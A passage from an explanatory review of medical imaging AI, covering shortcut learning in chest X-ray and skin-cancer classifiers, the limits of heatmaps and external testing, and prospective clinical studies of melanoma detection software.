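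The models still contained information about collapsed lungs. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the internal values from which each model produces its answer. On the hand-outlined images, it separated collapsed lungs from other images with an AUC of 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL, although both models had answered "no" every time. It may therefore be possible to partly fix the failure without training the models to detect new visual features, but Kale and Bajwa did not test a fix.

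## Tests at other hospitals and on altered images

A network that recognises chest drains instead of collapsed lungs can score well if its test images come from the same collection as its training images. Researchers expose such shortcuts by testing the network at other hospitals, or by altering one feature of an image, such as a ruler or a marker, and checking whether the output changes.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

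Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, ran what they believed was the first study of whether X-ray networks work at hospitals outside their training data. Their 158,323 frontal chest X-rays consisted of all of ChestX-ray14, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), plus 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospitals. Using CheXNet's architecture, they trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives each network's AUC for pneumonia on images it was not trained on.

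| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The group compared each network's performance at its home hospitals with its performance elsewhere, and it was significantly worse elsewhere in three of the five comparisons. The NIH network did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network did worse at NIH, and the pooled network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. The other two comparisons, both at Indiana, don't prove that the software works as well at other hospitals, because only 39 Indiana images had a pneumonia label and the NIH network's true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81.

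Zech and colleagues also considered using the software for screening, with a threshold that catches 95% of pneumonias. On the pooled test images, the network trained on X-rays from both hospitals cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia. At Indiana it cleared 23%, and only 1.3% of the people it flagged had the disease. This test was still generous to the software, because the group chose a new threshold for each set of images, which requires labels that a hospital buying the software may not have.

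Shortcuts may not explain all of the loss, because the three hospital systems also labelled their images differently and had different kinds of patients. Curators labelled the Indiana images by reading the reports, while software labelled the other two collections. The Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were bedside scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

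### Ranking patients by hospital

The pooled network had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The likely reason is that pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 14,515 of 42,396 images (34.2%) were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1,353 of 112,120 (1.2%) at the NIH.

Suppose a program ignores the lungs altogether, and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Its AUC is the chance that a random image with pneumonia outranks a random image without it, counting a tie as half. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia (91.5%) and 27,881 of the 138,648 images without it (20.1%). So

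AUC = 0.915 × 0.799 + ½ × (0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799) ≈ 0.857

The first product covers pairs in which the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and the bracket covers ties, where both come from the same hospital. Zech and colleagues ran this trivial program on their test images and got 0.861, which is higher than every result in the table from a single hospital, even though the program uses no information about the lungs.

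In about 73% of pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the image without it from the NIH. By the same arithmetic, the real network must have ranked roughly 98% or more of those pairs correctly to reach its overall AUC of 0.931, although it ranked only 80.5% of the pairs within Mount Sinai and 73.3% of those within the NIH correctly.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The token was not necessary, because when the group divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The group suspected that the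 network was also detecting small differences in machine settings, image processing or file compression.

Training and using software at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network also distinguished Mount Sinai X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could improve its pneumonia predictions by identifying the department.

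### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Sicker patients at Mount Sinai could explain some of the pooled network's success, since X-rays of its inpatients probably look more abnormal even without pneumonia. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five new collections. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of the combined patients had pneumonia. The collections differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The third column below shows the AUC of a program that ranks patients by hospital alone, calculated from the percentages.

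| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Hospital alone | Network, new images from both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal at the two home hospitals, the network did as well at Indiana as it did on their images. A ninefold difference in prevalence raised the home score to 0.860 or 0.807, depending on which hospital had more cases, and a 99-fold difference raised it further. None of this gain carried over to Indiana, which shows that a better score on pooled data can come entirely from how researchers assembled the data. The Indiana scores seem to fall as the home scores rise, but with 39 cases the confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish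 that the shortcut made the network worse at reading lungs.

### Ink and scale bars on skin images

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious spot with violet ink before removing it, so ink tends to appear in pictures of cancers. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink misleads a CNN already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, before and after drawing on the skin beside them, and then cropped the marked pictures to the lesion.

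| | Without ink | With ink | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas caught, of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same each time, so differences between patients cannot explain the 41 extra false alarms. The AUC fell by less than 0.05 while the false alarms more than tripled, so the ink mainly raised scores overall and affected their ranking less. Someone who looked only at the AUC would have missed most of the harm. The software also did better on the cropped pictures than on the originals without ink, which suggests that something else around the lesions had been raising the scores, or that the software works better on a close view.

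The group thought an excess of inked melanomas in the training images was the probable cause but had not checked this. It advised keeping ink out of pictures meant for a CNN.

In 2021, Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested the effect of the scale bars that many dermatoscopes print onto the picture. They overlaid bars from six manufacturers on images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, then had the images classified by Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial product trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a bar, it wrongly flagged 13 moles. Four of the six bars raised that to between 60 and all 107, while the other two made no significant difference to specificity. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC. A clinic could therefore get quite different results from the same software depending on which company made its camera. The bars were added digitally, but according to *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021),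 Winkler's group had checked that such overlays did not differ significantly from real rulers on the skin.

Members of the Stanford team had noticed something similar in their own classifier. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a reply to two published letters about such software, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) wrote that the classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when a ruler appeared in the picture. They attributed this to the training images, where rulers were more common beside cancers. Other researchers often cite this remark, but it is an observation and not a measurement. The 2017 paper has no count of rulers and no comparison of the same lesion with and without one, so the size of the effect in that classifier is unknown.

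*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier work that linked rulers in skin images with benign lesions, but its own count in the ISIC archive found only a weak link with malignant ones. Inserting a ruler into test images lowered accuracy somewhat. Inserting a black frame, which some dermatoscopes leave around the picture, changed the model's prediction from benign to malignant for almost all the samples.

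For *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), researchers blanked out each lesion's colours, then its outline, then its size, and trained networks on what remained. Accuracy fell at each step, but with nothing of medical value left in the images, the networks still classified them much better than chance. Features without medical value are common in the data that skin software learns from. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) counted 3,445 images with ruler marks, 621 with ink and 9,187 with darkened edges in the 2019 ISIC training set alone.

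### COVID-19 detectors

A shortcut works best when all the patients with a disease come from one source and all those without it from another. Many groups built their training sets this way early in the COVID-19 pandemic. To find out what such networks learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from journal figures and websites, with images without COVID-19 from ChestX-ray14, and trained a DenseNet-121.

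The networks performed very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of that performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. The group then trained on the Valencia images, which seemed safer because the positive and negative cases came from the same region and the same research team had published them. These networks also did well on new images from their own source but badly on images from other sources, apparently because the negative Valencia images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

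DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better on outside images. Counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it made no difference either, so the gap did not come from patients whose infection was not visible on the image.

To find the shortcuts, they trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays without COVID-19 to look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The redrawn lungs became cloudier, a real sign of the disease, but the program also changed the left and right markers, the written annotations and the brightness of the image edges. The group then altered images by hand. In one pair, putting the marker from the positive X-ray onto the negative one multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and the opposite swap divided them by about 280. Swapping random patches of the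 same size had as large an effect for at most four patches in a thousand. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive set, multiplied the odds by about 700.

Their results also show that external testing can miss a shortcut that exists at every hospital, because performance will not fall at a new one. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well on outside images. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients from front to back, because these patients cannot stand at the machine. Software that relied on the beam's direction could therefore pass an external test while using little information from the lungs. A good external result is necessary, and testing on altered images is a useful second check.

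### Photographs taken by patients

Using phones to give everyone a dermatologist's judgement would depend on photographs that patients take themselves. In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022) tested their own program, the 2021 version of the ModelDerm software that did poorly in the skin-tone study, on 1,282 photographs posted to a melanoma forum on Reddit. Using images from Korean hospitals, they set the program's threshold to catch about 90% of cancers, and they kept that threshold for the other sets.

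| | Korean hospitals | Edinburgh collection | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.925 | 0.800 |
| Sensitivity | 90.1% | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| Specificity | 91.7% | 52.0% | 77.0% |

In the Reddit photographs, the program missed about 40 of 123 malignant lesions. Part of the fall in AUC may come from the reference standard, because four dermatologists and a plastic surgeon decided the diagnoses by vote, mostly without a biopsy. The group's software rated 495 of the photographs as poor quality. Sensitivity was 53% on these and 74% on the better ones, while specificity was higher on the poor ones and the AUC hardly differed. Poor quality lowered the program's scores without greatly changing their order, much as ink had raised them.

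Han and colleagues concluded that the program was about as accurate as general physicians. Six physicians who saw the same photographs without patient histories had an average sensitivity of 58% and specificity of 71%, counting a result as positive if any of their three suggested diagnoses was a cancer. That is a modest standard, since none of the six had more than three years of experience and two were in their first year after qualifying. The physicians had one advantage over the program, which was that poor picture quality did not reduce their accuracy.

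### Thresholds at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found an even larger gap between how well models ranked chest X-rays and how well their thresholds worked. They trained two models on ChestX-ray14: a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then tested both on 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, with panels of radiologists as the reference standard.

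The DenseNet's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and in Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the test labels were cleaner, as five radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images. The thresholds set on NIH images transferred much less well. The DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) dropped from 42% at the NIH to under 1% at Stanford (one of 121 cases), and for an enlarged heart it dropped from 41% to 14%. The network still ranked the Stanford patients well for both findings, with AUCs above 0.82. For some other findings sensitivity rose, so a hospital could not have corrected the error by shifting every threshold in the same direction.

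A buyer who asked only for an external AUC would have judged this software fit for Stanford.

### Why heatmaps do not settle the matter

Manufacturers and researchers often offer heatmaps as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor will notice when the software responds to the wrong part of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to find possible shortcuts. The maps highlighted markers and image edges, but only swapping the markers proved that the network relied on them.

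A map alone can overstate or understate how much a classifier relies on a feature. The method in *CAMEO* (2026) responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges and regularly highlights the ruler in the corner of skin images, so a bright ruler may reflect the mapping method as much as the classifier. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the maps singled out the metal token only after they subtracted the average signal from the rest of the picture. The token was the strongest clue to the hospital, but most of the other regions also revealed it.

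Even when a heatmap highlights the lungs, the network may not be relying on signs of disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, and found that its positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. Such differences affect the whole image, including the lungs, so a network could use them to classify X-rays while its heatmap highlighted the lungs.

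Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help to catch errors. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the DenseNet's heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time. When radiologists were asked to mark a single point, it fell inside the area 88.8% of the time. For every finding that the network had called positive, the group then measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest. They compared this with the distance between the network's output and its threshold, a simple gauge of confidence. The table gives the AUC of each measure for separating correct calls from wrong ones.

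| DenseNet's positive calls | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| AUC of the heatmap measure | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| AUC of the confidence measure | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Confidence was a weak guide to which calls were wrong, and the heatmap was mostly no help. Combining the two never improved error detection by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi the combination did worse than confidence alone, because concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi. If the Hanoi hospitals had acted only on the half of the calls with the highest confidence, the share of wrong calls would have fallen from 57% to 42%. Choosing the half with the most concentrated heatmaps would have lowered it only to 50%.

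This is partly because a DenseNet's class activation map is only a breakdown of its score, so it cannot independently check that score. The transformer's maps were no better. Neither were two other mapping methods the group tried on smaller samples, apart from some signal for the DenseNet in Hanoi.

DeGrave and colleagues wanted explanation methods to be a condition of clinical use, while Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals rely on confidence instead. The two positions are compatible, because researchers auditing a network can use maps from many images to form a suspicion and then test it by altering images, but a doctor with one patient and one map cannot run that test.

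### Remedies

Cropping is the easiest remedy and worked well against ink. It suits skin lesions because they have an edge to crop to. In X-rays, a model can identify the hospital from most parts of the image, so cropping out the corner with the marker would remove only one of many clues. Automatic versions can be crude. *CAMEO* suppresses a fixed zone in the upper right of its heatmaps because rulers tend to appear there in the HAM10000 images. A collection with rulers elsewhere would need a different rule.

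Another approach is to break the link between the shortcut and the disease during training. In *Targeted Data Augmentation*, researchers added frames and rulers to training images, and far fewer predictions then switched when a frame or ruler appeared in a test image. *RoentMod* (2025) applies a similar idea to chest X-rays, using a program that adds findings to real images. Tests with these images showed that many public networks that detect several diseases at once used one disease as a clue to another. Adding the edited images to a network's training data raised its AUC by 3 to 19% on internal tests and improved it for five of six findings on external tests. This approach only works for shortcuts that researchers have already thought of.

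Training on data from more hospitals may help. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 at Indiana, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one hospital each, though the confidence intervals overlap. But their tests on engineered collections show that pooling can also create a shortcut if the disease is more common at one hospital. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should therefore supply both positive and negative cases. *Training certified detectives* supports them, having found no sharpness or contrast shortcuts in three COVID-19 collections curated by medical professionals. More data does not help if it is the wrong kind, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out in presenting a tool that searches large collections for suspect images before training. A better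 network design does not seem to solve the problem either. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a comparison across four large chest X-ray collections in which no architecture consistently handled a change of hospital.

Foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections and then adapted to particular tasks, also have this problem. *RoentMod* found the same reliance on other diseases in many of them. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal values of vision-language models and could identify which part of a collection an image came from. The methods that removed this information also made the models worse at their medical task, and the method that removed the most worsened them the most. This evidence is thin because the group worked from file folders rather than verified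 hospital names. In the same study, a network first trained on unlabelled chest X-rays transferred better from the NIH to Stanford than one pretrained on everyday photographs, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.82, but the group kept no record of the repeat runs needed to tell whether the gap could be chance.

The most consistent failure in these tests was a misplaced threshold. If the network still ranks images well at a new hospital, as it did for oedema at Stanford, the hospital can recover much of the lost sensitivity by choosing a new threshold on its own images. That requires labelled cases, which are scarce when a disease is rare. Indiana's 3,807 X-rays contained 39 pneumonias, and if a new threshold caught 35 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. Retraining the network on local images takes even more cases, and at a hospital like Mount Sinai the network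 could learn to recognise whether an X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department.

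## Skin cancer software tested on patients in clinics

In the tests described so far, researchers ran the software on stored images. Prospective studies use new patients and the clinic's own cameras. Nobody can drop blurry pictures or awkward cases after seeing the results, and the team has to fix the threshold before it knows the diagnoses. Ideally, the software also judges lesions that no doctor has picked out as suspicious. Most prospective studies of skin software have not included such lesions, because they use biopsy as the reference standard and doctors usually biopsy only lesions they find suspicious.

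### PROVE-AI at a New York cancer centre

*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) reports the PROVE-AI study, which tested a free program called ADAE at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. ADAE averages the outputs of 18 CNN models and won a 2020 public contest that drew 3,308 teams. The researchers enrolled 435 patients who had already agreed to a biopsy to rule out melanoma. They set the program's threshold in advance, at the level that had caught 95% of the melanomas in the contest's test images. The pathologists did not know the program's scores.

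The patients had 603 lesions, of which 95 were melanomas. ADAE caught 92 of them, a sensitivity of 96.8% (95% confidence interval 91.1% to 98.9%). Its specificity was 37.4%, so it cleared 190 of the 508 other lesions and flagged 318. The 318 included all 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas, which also need treatment. A clinic that biopsied everything the software flagged would have removed more than three other lesions for each melanoma.

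The threshold from the contest also worked well in the clinic. The AUC in the clinic was 0.857, close to the 0.854 on contest images that had a biopsy result. The AUC for the contest as a whole was higher, at 0.949, probably because the images included many easy, harmless lesions.

The choice of lesions also affected ADAE's specificity within the study. One dermatologist supplied 389 lesions, only 23 of them melanomas, and ADAE's specificity on them was 45%. Another supplied 56 lesions, 29 of them melanomas, and ADAE flagged all 27 of the others. A doctor who biopsies only the most worrying spots gives the software harmless lesions that look like cancer, which lowers its specificity.

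Ninety-six percent of the participants were White, and none of the lesions came from patients with the two darkest skin types. Specificity was lower in patients aged 65 and over (24%) and for lesions on the head and neck (17%).

Every patient had the biopsy whatever the score, but after seeing the score, the dermatologists recorded what they would do if they could change the plan. They would have skipped 175 biopsies, 171 of lesions that were not melanoma and four of invasive melanomas. That is about 43 unneeded biopsies avoided for each melanoma missed, so skipping them is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a missed melanoma is less than about 43 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. The dermatologists did not answer the same question before seeing the score, so some of the 175 changes might have come from just being asked to reconsider.

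### The same software in eight German hospitals

In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) tested ADAE on 1,910 suspicious lesions from 1,716 patients at eight university hospitals, which used four different camera set-ups. Surgeons removed every lesion. The researchers took six photographs of each lesion and averaged ADAE's scores. They used one hospital's lesions to choose a threshold with a sensitivity of at least 85%, then tested ADAE on the 1,571 lesions from the other seven.

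The dermatologists had recorded a diagnosis at the examination. The first two rows of the table are the published results, and the last two are calculated from Heinlein and colleagues' counts of lesions that either the doctor or the software classified correctly.

| | Melanomas flagged, of 653 | Other lesions cleared, of 918 |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 479 (73.4%) | 760 (82.8%) |
| ADAE | 602 (92.2%) | 618 (67.3%) |
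| Flag if either does | 623 (95.4%) | 545 (59.4%) |
| Flag only if both do | 458 (70.1%) | 833 (90.7%) |

Heinlein and colleagues suggest that doctor and software together could beat either alone, since at least one of them was right on 95.4% of the melanomas and 90.7% of the other lesions. But no simple rule for combining their answers achieves both figures. A clinic that acts when either one flags a lesion catches 95.4% of melanomas but wrongly flags more of the other lesions. A clinic that acts only when both flag it correctly clears 90.7% of the other lesions but misses more melanomas than the dermatologists did alone.

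The dermatologists were also safer than their 73.4% sensitivity suggests. They judged 174 of the 653 melanomas not to be melanoma, but they had suspected all 653 enough to have them removed and sent to a pathologist.

Heinlein and colleagues report that ADAE's average of sensitivity and specificity was higher than the dermatologists' (79.8% against 78.1%), with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁵, although the confidence intervals of the two averages overlap. The p-value seems to be so small because they ran the test on 1,000 computer resamplings of the same patients, which can make even a trivial difference look certain. ADAE's gains in sensitivity and losses in specificity are large enough to be convincing without the p-value.

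Results varied between hospitals. At one, specificity was 33.3% and the AUC was 0.775, compared with an AUC of 0.921 at the other six combined. Its patients were somewhat older and had larger lesions, and more of the lesions were unpigmented. Among unpigmented lesions across the study, ADAE detected 37.5% of melanomas and the dermatologists detected 87.5%, although there were very few such cases. The software classified lesions only as melanoma or not melanoma, so the 30 of 49 basal cell carcinomas it classified as not melanoma counted as correct.

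The same program had a specificity of 37% in New York and 67% in Germany. The German test used a threshold that allowed more missed melanomas, and it had six photographs of each lesion. Melanomas made up 42% of its lesions, compared with 16% in New York. Given these differences, nobody could have predicted the German specificity from the New York result.

### Family doctors in Sweden

In Sweden, as in several other European countries, patients usually take a worrying mole to a family doctor first. Papachristou, Söderholm and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support for the detection*, gave doctors at 36 primary care centres a phone app, Dermalyser, to use on lesions they found at least slightly suspicious. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* describes an early prototype, trained on 6,714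 dermoscopy images, that returned one of two messages, either that melanoma could not be excluded or that there were no signs of it.

The doctors photographed 253 lesions in 228 patients, and 21 proved to be melanomas. The AUC was 0.960, with a "maximum" sensitivity of 95.2% and specificity of 84.5%, or 20 melanomas caught and about 36 false alarms. With 21 melanomas, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%. The word "maximum" suggests that the researchers picked the best point on the ROC curve after they had the results, which would overstate the app's accuracy.

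Whatever the app showed, the doctors removed the lesion or referred the patient to a dermatologist, so an error by the app could not harm anyone. The researchers warned against using the app on all of a patient's moles, which they thought could produce "an unmanageable number of false-positive results", according to AJMC's *AI based smartphone app proves reliable in diagnosis of melanoma*.

### DERM in the UK's health service

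DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, already helps sort patients in the National Health Service. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported its results at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022. Some of the paper's authors worked for Skin Analytics.

Family doctors referred patients with suspected skin cancer to a photography hub, where a photographer or healthcare assistant took pictures with an iPhone and a dermoscopic lens. The DERM software then assigned each lesion to one of seven classes, from melanoma to benign. If a lesion crossed the threshold for melanoma, DERM reported melanoma even when a harmless growth was more likely. Patients with only benign results were eligible for discharge, and the others stayed on the urgent pathway.

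About 80% of the two hospitals' suspected skin cancer referrals went through this system, so its patients resembled an ordinary clinic's much more closely than the patients in New York or Germany did. Only 249 of the 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome were melanomas. The company replaced version A of the software with version B in April 2022.

| | Version A, Birmingham | Version A, West Suffolk | Version B, Birmingham | Version B, West Suffolk |
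|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised as melanoma | 133 of 140 | 32 of 33 | 58 of 58 | 18 of 18 |
| Cancers recognised as cancer | 722 of 752 | 149 of 150 | 178 of 180 | 68 of 68 |
| Cancers and precancers referred | 93.4% | 94.9% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Harmless lesions cleared | 49.4% | 40.7% | 73.4% | 70.1% |
| Patients marked for discharge | 1,393 | 168 | 1,486 | 297 |
| Discharges overturned by a dermatologist | 502 | 81 | 588 | 146 |
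| Cancers among those overturned | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Version B cleared many more harmless lesions and referred every cancer, but it referred a smaller share of cancers and precancers combined. The two versions were tested on different patients, so some of the change may not be due to the software.

A consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed all 3,344 cases that DERM had marked for discharge, so no patient in this evaluation was discharged on the software's decision alone. The reviewer overturned 1,317 of the decisions (39%). The hospitals' own dermatologists later discharged 476 of those 1,317 patients, which suggests that the reviewer was more cautious than they were. The 2,027 patients whose discharge the reviewer upheld never reached a hospital dermatologist. The system therefore reduced the hospitals' caseload but shifted part of the work to the company's reviewer.

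Without the reviewer, version A would have discharged patients with 12 skin cancers among 1,561 cases, about one in 130. Version B would have discharged no patient found to have skin cancer among 1,783 cases, a result compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 600. For 1,049 of those patients, the result rests on one remote reading of phone pictures and on none having come back with a cancer in the same lesion. Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely drop the second reading. The version B figures make this plausible, but if both the software and the reviewer mistook a cancer for a harmless spot, it would have counted as a correct discharge unless the patient returned.

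DERM also did not assess open ulcers, lesions too large for the lens, or lesions on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, where melanoma most often develops in people with dark skin. The 94 lesions with a final diagnosis in patients with the two darkest skin types included one basal cell carcinoma and no melanomas, too few to measure DERM's sensitivity. DERM cleared 44% of the harmless lesions in these patients.

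Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, found only moderate agreement between DERM's outputs when different cameras took the pictures. They also note that the company uses different thresholds in live clinics than in their study, so accuracy measured in one setting does not directly apply to the other.

### What the pooled figures hide

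*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a meta-analysis from March 2026, combined 11 prospective studies with more than 2,500 participants. Software and dermatologists appeared equally accurate, with a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6% for software, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists.

The individual results vary too widely for the averages to mean much. Software sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100%, and specificity from 37.4% to 98.3%. Dermatologists' sensitivity ranged from 41.8% to 96.6%, and their specificity from 29.3% to 97.0%. The table shows the five studies that measured software on its own, with dermatologists' figures where the same study reported them.

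| Software | Melanomas | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE, New York | 95 | 96.8% | 37.4% | | |
| DERM, two versions at two hospitals | 249 | 95.0% to 100% | 58.8% to 80.9% | | |
| Two FotoFinder programs, 2021 | 59 | 83.1% and 88.1% | 75.3% and 78.8% | 96.6% | 29.3% |
| Two phone-based programs, 2023 | 55 | 16.4% and 50.9% | 94.0% and 98.3% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
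| FotoFinder, 2023 | 38 | 81.6% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 72.1% |

The pooled 80.9% is the unweighted average of ten software results from these five studies, so DERM's 18 melanomas from West Suffolk count as much as its 140 from Birmingham. Four of the ten results are DERM's, and leaving them out would lower the average to 69.5%. Leaving out the single result of 16.4% would raise it to 88.1%. Because the average changes this much depending on which results are included, it cannot show that software matches dermatologists.

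The three studies in which software and dermatologists judged the same patients are more informative. In each, software was more specific than the dermatologists and either about as sensitive or less sensitive. The German study found the reverse, but the meta-analysis left out its software results because the analysis was retrospective. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the teams set different thresholds. The dermatologists' specificity of 29.3% in the 2021 study is also artificially low, because the researchers counted a decision to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma.

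In nine of the 11 studies, researchers enrolled only patients with suspicious, pigmented or mole-like lesions, so the pooled figures do not apply to everyone who visits a clinic.

### Apps for the public

Consumer apps come closest to the 2017 hope of putting a dermatologist's judgement on every phone, but they have performed poorly. Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, found two systematic reviews of such apps, covering 11 studies. Sensitivity ranged from 0% to 98% and specificity from 19% to 100%. The apps often rated melanomas as impossible to evaluate, and both reviews concluded that people cannot rely on them to detect skin cancer.

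Results for SkinVision, a Dutch app with about 900,000 users in 2018, have differed considerably between studies. The app uses ordinary close-up photographs taken without a dermatoscope. Sangers and colleagues (2022) reported a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 70.4% in a Dutch hospital study. A Basel study by Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022), found an AUC of 0.62 by one reference standard and 0.72 by another.

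The Basel team examined 1,204 pigmented lesions in 114 patients who had previously had a melanoma or were at high risk of one. It compared the SkinVision app with dermatologists and with two whole-body imaging systems that have their own software. Under the first standard, a lesion counted as benign only if the dermatologist and both systems judged it benign. That left 75 "positive" lesions, of which the app had flagged 31, giving its sensitivity of 41%. Most of the 75 were probably harmless, since pathologists found only six melanomas in the whole study. The 41% therefore measures how often the app flagged lesions that the dermatologist or at least one imaging system had not judged benign.

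The second standard was the pathologist's diagnosis of the 61 lesions that surgeons removed. The app caught five of the six melanomas, or 83%, which is close to the Dutch result, though with only six cases the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Its specificity was 60% on these lesions, which surgeons had removed because a doctor or one of the imaging systems flagged them as suspicious. The Dutch study counted all skin cancers and precancers as disease and included harmless lesions for comparison, whereas the Basel study looked only for melanoma. Most of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from what each team counted as disease and which lesions it checked.

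The most important Basel finding for users is that SkinVision flagged 224 lesions, about two per patient, while the dermatologists flagged nine, including five of the six melanomas. If those six were the only melanomas present, about one in 45 of the lesions the app flagged was a melanoma. Jahn and colleagues did not tell the patients the app's results because there were so many false positives. Surgeons did not remove lesions that only SkinVision had flagged, so a melanoma that it alone had spotted would have counted as a false positive.

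Even this test took place in a hospital, during a study visit. At home, people would choose the spots and take the pictures themselves, and Han and colleagues' results with photographs from Reddit suggest that more cancers would be missed.

### DermaSensor, which measures scattered light

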